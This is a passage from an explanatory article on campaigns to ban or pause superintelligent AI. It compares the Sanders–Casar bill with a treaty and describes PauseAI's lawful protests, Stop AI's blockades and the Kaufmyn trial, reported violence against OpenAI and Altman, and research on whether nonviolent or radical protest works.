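The bill's permanence has put off some people who want strict regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far, though he accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

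Any later Congress can repeal an American law, including a permanent ban. Unless it is repealed, though, a permanent ban stays in force however good the evidence of safety becomes, while a well-drafted pause can end without another vote. Someone who thinks companies will exaggerate their evidence will see this as an advantage of the ban. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will think that lives are lost every year the ban continues after the safety problem is really solved.

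The sponsors have not always distinguished between the two ideas. On the day they announced the bill, Sanders posted on X calling for an immediate global pause, and Marcus did not object to that message. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. As he described it, the restriction would last until people had better control of the situation. That would make it a pause, with a condition closer to PauseAI's than to the original bill's.

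### Joining a statute to a treaty

The table compares an American statute with a treaty.

| | US statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | People and companies within US jurisdiction | States that join |
| Who enforces it | Prosecutors, courts and a federal department | Member governments, with checks by an international agency |
| Speed | Months, if Congress and the president agree | Usually years |
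| Reach abroad | Limited, mostly through export controls | The territory of every member |
| How it ends | A new act of Congress | Withdrawal, often after a few months' notice |

An American president can usually leave a treaty more easily than Congress can repeal a law. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each without a vote in Congress. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and, in practice, usually 60 of the 100 senators. Campaigners who want the American ban to last therefore have reason to seek a statute even if a treaty already exists.

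Sanders and Casar recognise that foreign laboratories could keep working on superintelligence. Their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development in other countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty and criminal law can work together. It requires each member to pass criminal laws that forbid people on its territory, and its citizens abroad, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Congress passed the American law in 1998, eighteen months after the United States ratified the convention. PauseAI's treaty could include the same duty. Each member would make it a crime to start a large training run without the agency's approval, and national courts would punish offenders, which an international agency cannot do.

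The American chemical weapons law also shows the risk of broad definitions. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car and front door of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. A ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence would give prosecutors at least as much discretion.

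PauseAI already supports holding developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems, though it does not say whether developers would pay damages or go to prison. This liability applies only after somebody has committed a crime, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill makes a developer guilty as soon as the forbidden system exists. Liability suits everyday misuse such as fraud, but it is a poor deterrent to a catastrophe, because there might be no court left to hear the case.

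A judge can also stop a company without a criminal law. A civil suit from November 2026 seeks to freeze frontier development, though an order would normally bind only the defendants and those working with them.

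## Lawful protest or civil disobedience

Either kind of ban needs politicians' support, and PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether activists should break the law to win it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to take illegal direct action while they were involved in PauseAI, but its leaders refused. According to Transformer, PauseAI says the two founded Stop AI because of this refusal. Kirchner had helped PauseAI organise a protest as recently as 2024, but Elmore says she expelled both men.

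### The case for each method

In October 2024, before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, Stop AI said its members would block the gate, return each time the police released them, and continue until a judge kept them in custody. At trial they would argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm. The group also claimed that a few people could very easily stop AGI by repeatedly blocking AI offices and data centres. One of its own organisers thought the sit-ins would only annoy OpenAI and attract attention, and that many other communities would have to restrict the data, hardware and uses of AI. His view is much more plausible, because OpenAI's staff can work from home and it doesn't train its models in the office.

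Stop AI put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, far higher than the 14% to 30% in the expert surveys it cited. Its moral argument for sit-ins doesn't require such a high figure. If a sit-in lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average in a world of eight billion people, and most people would think that justified trespassing. But a sit-in that turned the public against the cause could raise the chance by as much, so the argument depends mainly on whether sit-ins help.

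PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law. Elmore told Goldman that her group seeks "democratic change through democratic means". She said it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views. This caution suits PauseAI's demand for a treaty, because ministers and diplomats would have to negotiate it and might not want to meet a group whose members were awaiting trial.

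Reichstadter came from a different tradition. According to UnHerd (2026), he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Florida mayor's office in 2022. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. He said in a video from the bridge that "civil resistance works," but the court did not change its decision.

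### Marches and sit-ins

PauseAI held its first protest in 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In May 2024, about a week before an AI summit in Seoul, its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries, but only about 20 people came to the London protest. The crowds have since grown, from a few dozen people at a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 to about 300 at the peak of a London march in February 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* The organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

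PauseAI organised that march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Many marchers were worried about data centres, water use or the theft of artists' work, so the turnout is a poor measure of support for a treaty. In April 2026 PauseAI US demonstrated on Capitol Hill and arranged meetings with members of Congress.

Stop AI began its blockades in the autumn of 2024. According to a Stop AI trial notice, the group's founders blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. On 22 February 2025, members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. The group had said at least six people would risk arrest, but police arrested three, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. That month, a Stop AI protester also jumped on stage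 at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. California Insider reports that he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology, or at least to meet and explain what gave him the right to endanger society. Amodei didn't reply. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

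These actions attracted a lot of attention for such a small group. In November 2025 a member of the activists' legal team made national news by serving Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage. But Stop AI has not gained a large following from the attention. Only about 20 members and one news outlet came to a press conference before a 2026 trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

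### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The defendant was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher in her late sixties and the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She had sat in front of the chained doors in February 2025. Police told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with misdemeanour counts of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

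Her lawyer planned to argue necessity. In California this defence excuses a crime if the defendant proves that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate lawful alternative and did not create a greater danger. She must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary. Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". Her side wanted Altman to testify, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

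The existence of a lawful alternative was probably the hardest point for Kaufmyn to answer. She could have protested legally on the pavement a few feet away, as PauseAI had been protesting legally for nearly two years. She could have replied that legal protest had failed to stop the companies, but her own protest was unlikely to stop them either, because it took place on a Saturday, when few people would have been going to work.

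The jury convicted her on all four charges in June 2026. ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, reported that the jurors did not accept that the danger justified breaking the law, but it is unclear whether the judge let them consider a necessity defence. American judges often keep that defence from juries in protest cases, and then a guilty verdict means only that the jurors believed the defendant had blocked the door. One jury's acquittal doesn't bind other courts, so winning would not necessarily have left Stop AI free to go on blocking entrances, as the group had suggested it might.

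The judge gave Kaufmyn 14 days in jail. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that she would serve seven, because each day served counts as two. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. She was due to begin her sentence on 14 August.

In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn said from jail that AI might eventually kill everyone. She also blamed it for surveillance, job losses and deaths in Gaza. Harms that are already happening would be easier to prove in court than a future extinction, but a sit-in at one office would do little to prevent them.

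Kaufmyn may be the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI development. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had been in the same jail in December 2025. Police accused him of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, and KQED reported that the jail was holding him without bond.

### The lockdown and the firebomb

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were originally due to stand trial together on 21 November 2025. In a notice for a press conference, Stop AI quoted Kirchner as saying that its members had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. He did not appear in court, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. That day OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, after callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people".

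Stop AI said that a senior member, Kirchner, had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US responded by stressing its commitment to nonviolence and the law. Kirchner disappeared, so no court has tested the allegations. When Kaufmyn's trial began, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since his disappearance, and she used the group's livestream to ask him to get in touch.

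On 10 April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's San Francisco home. They allege he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. No one was hurt. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) lists attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device among the local charges. He also faces federal charges.

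Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, but its outcome is unclear.

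Two days after the attack, someone fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the firebombing and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member, but he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages on its chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he received a firm yes and stopped using the forum, several months before the attack.

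### Talk of extinction

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both groups, thinks they share responsibility for violence of this kind. She doesn't accuse Elmore of advocating it, but argues that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent can radicalise young, anxious followers without ever calling for violence. At least one campaigner, the podcaster John Sherman, has gone further than warnings, calling burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him in 2025 but soon parted ways with him after the remark came to light.

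Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replies that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He also warns that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. He says the Luddites, English textile workers who resisted machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI argues that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

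Both effects are possible, and two cases can't show which is stronger. A researcher would have to compare people who joined these groups with similar people who heard the same warnings but didn't join. If the allegations are true, Kirchner's case is harder for Stop AI to dismiss than Moreno-Gama's, because Kirchner co-founded the group. But Stop AI says his colleagues stopped him from getting weapons and reported him, and someone acting alone has no colleagues to do that.

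Like the campaigners, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have warned about extinction, by signing a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies therefore share the blame if such warnings are irresponsible. If the danger is real, the public needs to hear about it, and the campaigners' duty is to make clear that violence is not an acceptable response.

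### The 3.5% figure

Stop AI has cited a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that nonviolent movements succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The figure is based on research by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak.

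Those campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. Rulers can fall quickly when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying them. A ban on AI, by contrast, needs a government that stays in place and enforces the law for decades.

Even for revolutions, the figure has exceptions. Chenoweth has since identified two, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and has warned against using the figure to make predictions. Few campaigns become so large. Those that do probably have wide public support already, so the size of the crowd may be partly a sign that a movement is winning rather than the reason it wins.

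The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020 are a closer comparison for a policy demand. Polls suggested that 15 to 26 million Americans took part, or roughly 4.5% to 8% of the population, yet Congress never passed the police reform bill named after Floyd. The total covers several weeks of protests rather than a single peak, so this is not a strict test. Other laws have passed without any mass protest.

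Both groups are far from such numbers. In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, or 8,000 times the London march at its peak. If the 2025 protest drew 40 people, turnout grew 7.5-fold in eight months. At that rate, turnout would reach 2.4 million in another three years, but protests almost never keep growing so fast.

### Radical and moderate wings

Civil disobedience can also affect support for campaigners who obey the law. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran experiments in which people read about different kinds of protest. Reading about extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway, made people less supportive of the movement that used them. This suggests that Stop AI's blockades may reduce support for the group.

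PauseAI might still benefit from other groups' radical tactics. In two experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described a movement with a moderate and a radical group to about 2,800 people. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A study of British climate protests found a similar pattern when Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation.

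These results give PauseAI a reason to keep its own protests lawful, but not necessarily to want Stop AI to do the same. However, any benefit to PauseAI from Stop AI's tactics depends on people telling the groups apart, which is difficult when their names are so similar. After the firebombing, Elmore complained that people had smeared PauseAI US by linking it to the attack. In the 2022 experiments, radical demands, unlike radical tactics, did not increase support for the moderates. That is discouraging for PauseAI US, which hopes that calling for a treaty will make milder safety measures easier to pass. But the experiments measured support for organisations, and a politician choosing between two bills might react differently.

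Violence seems less likely to work than sit-ins. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) found that an armed wing did not, on average, help a mass nonviolent campaign succeed, and tended to reduce the number of people who took part. Stop AI would need millions of ordinary people to reach its 3.5%, and many of them would stay away from a movement they thought was dangerous. After the attack on Altman's home, Sizemore said some of the group's members were worried that people would associate them with it.
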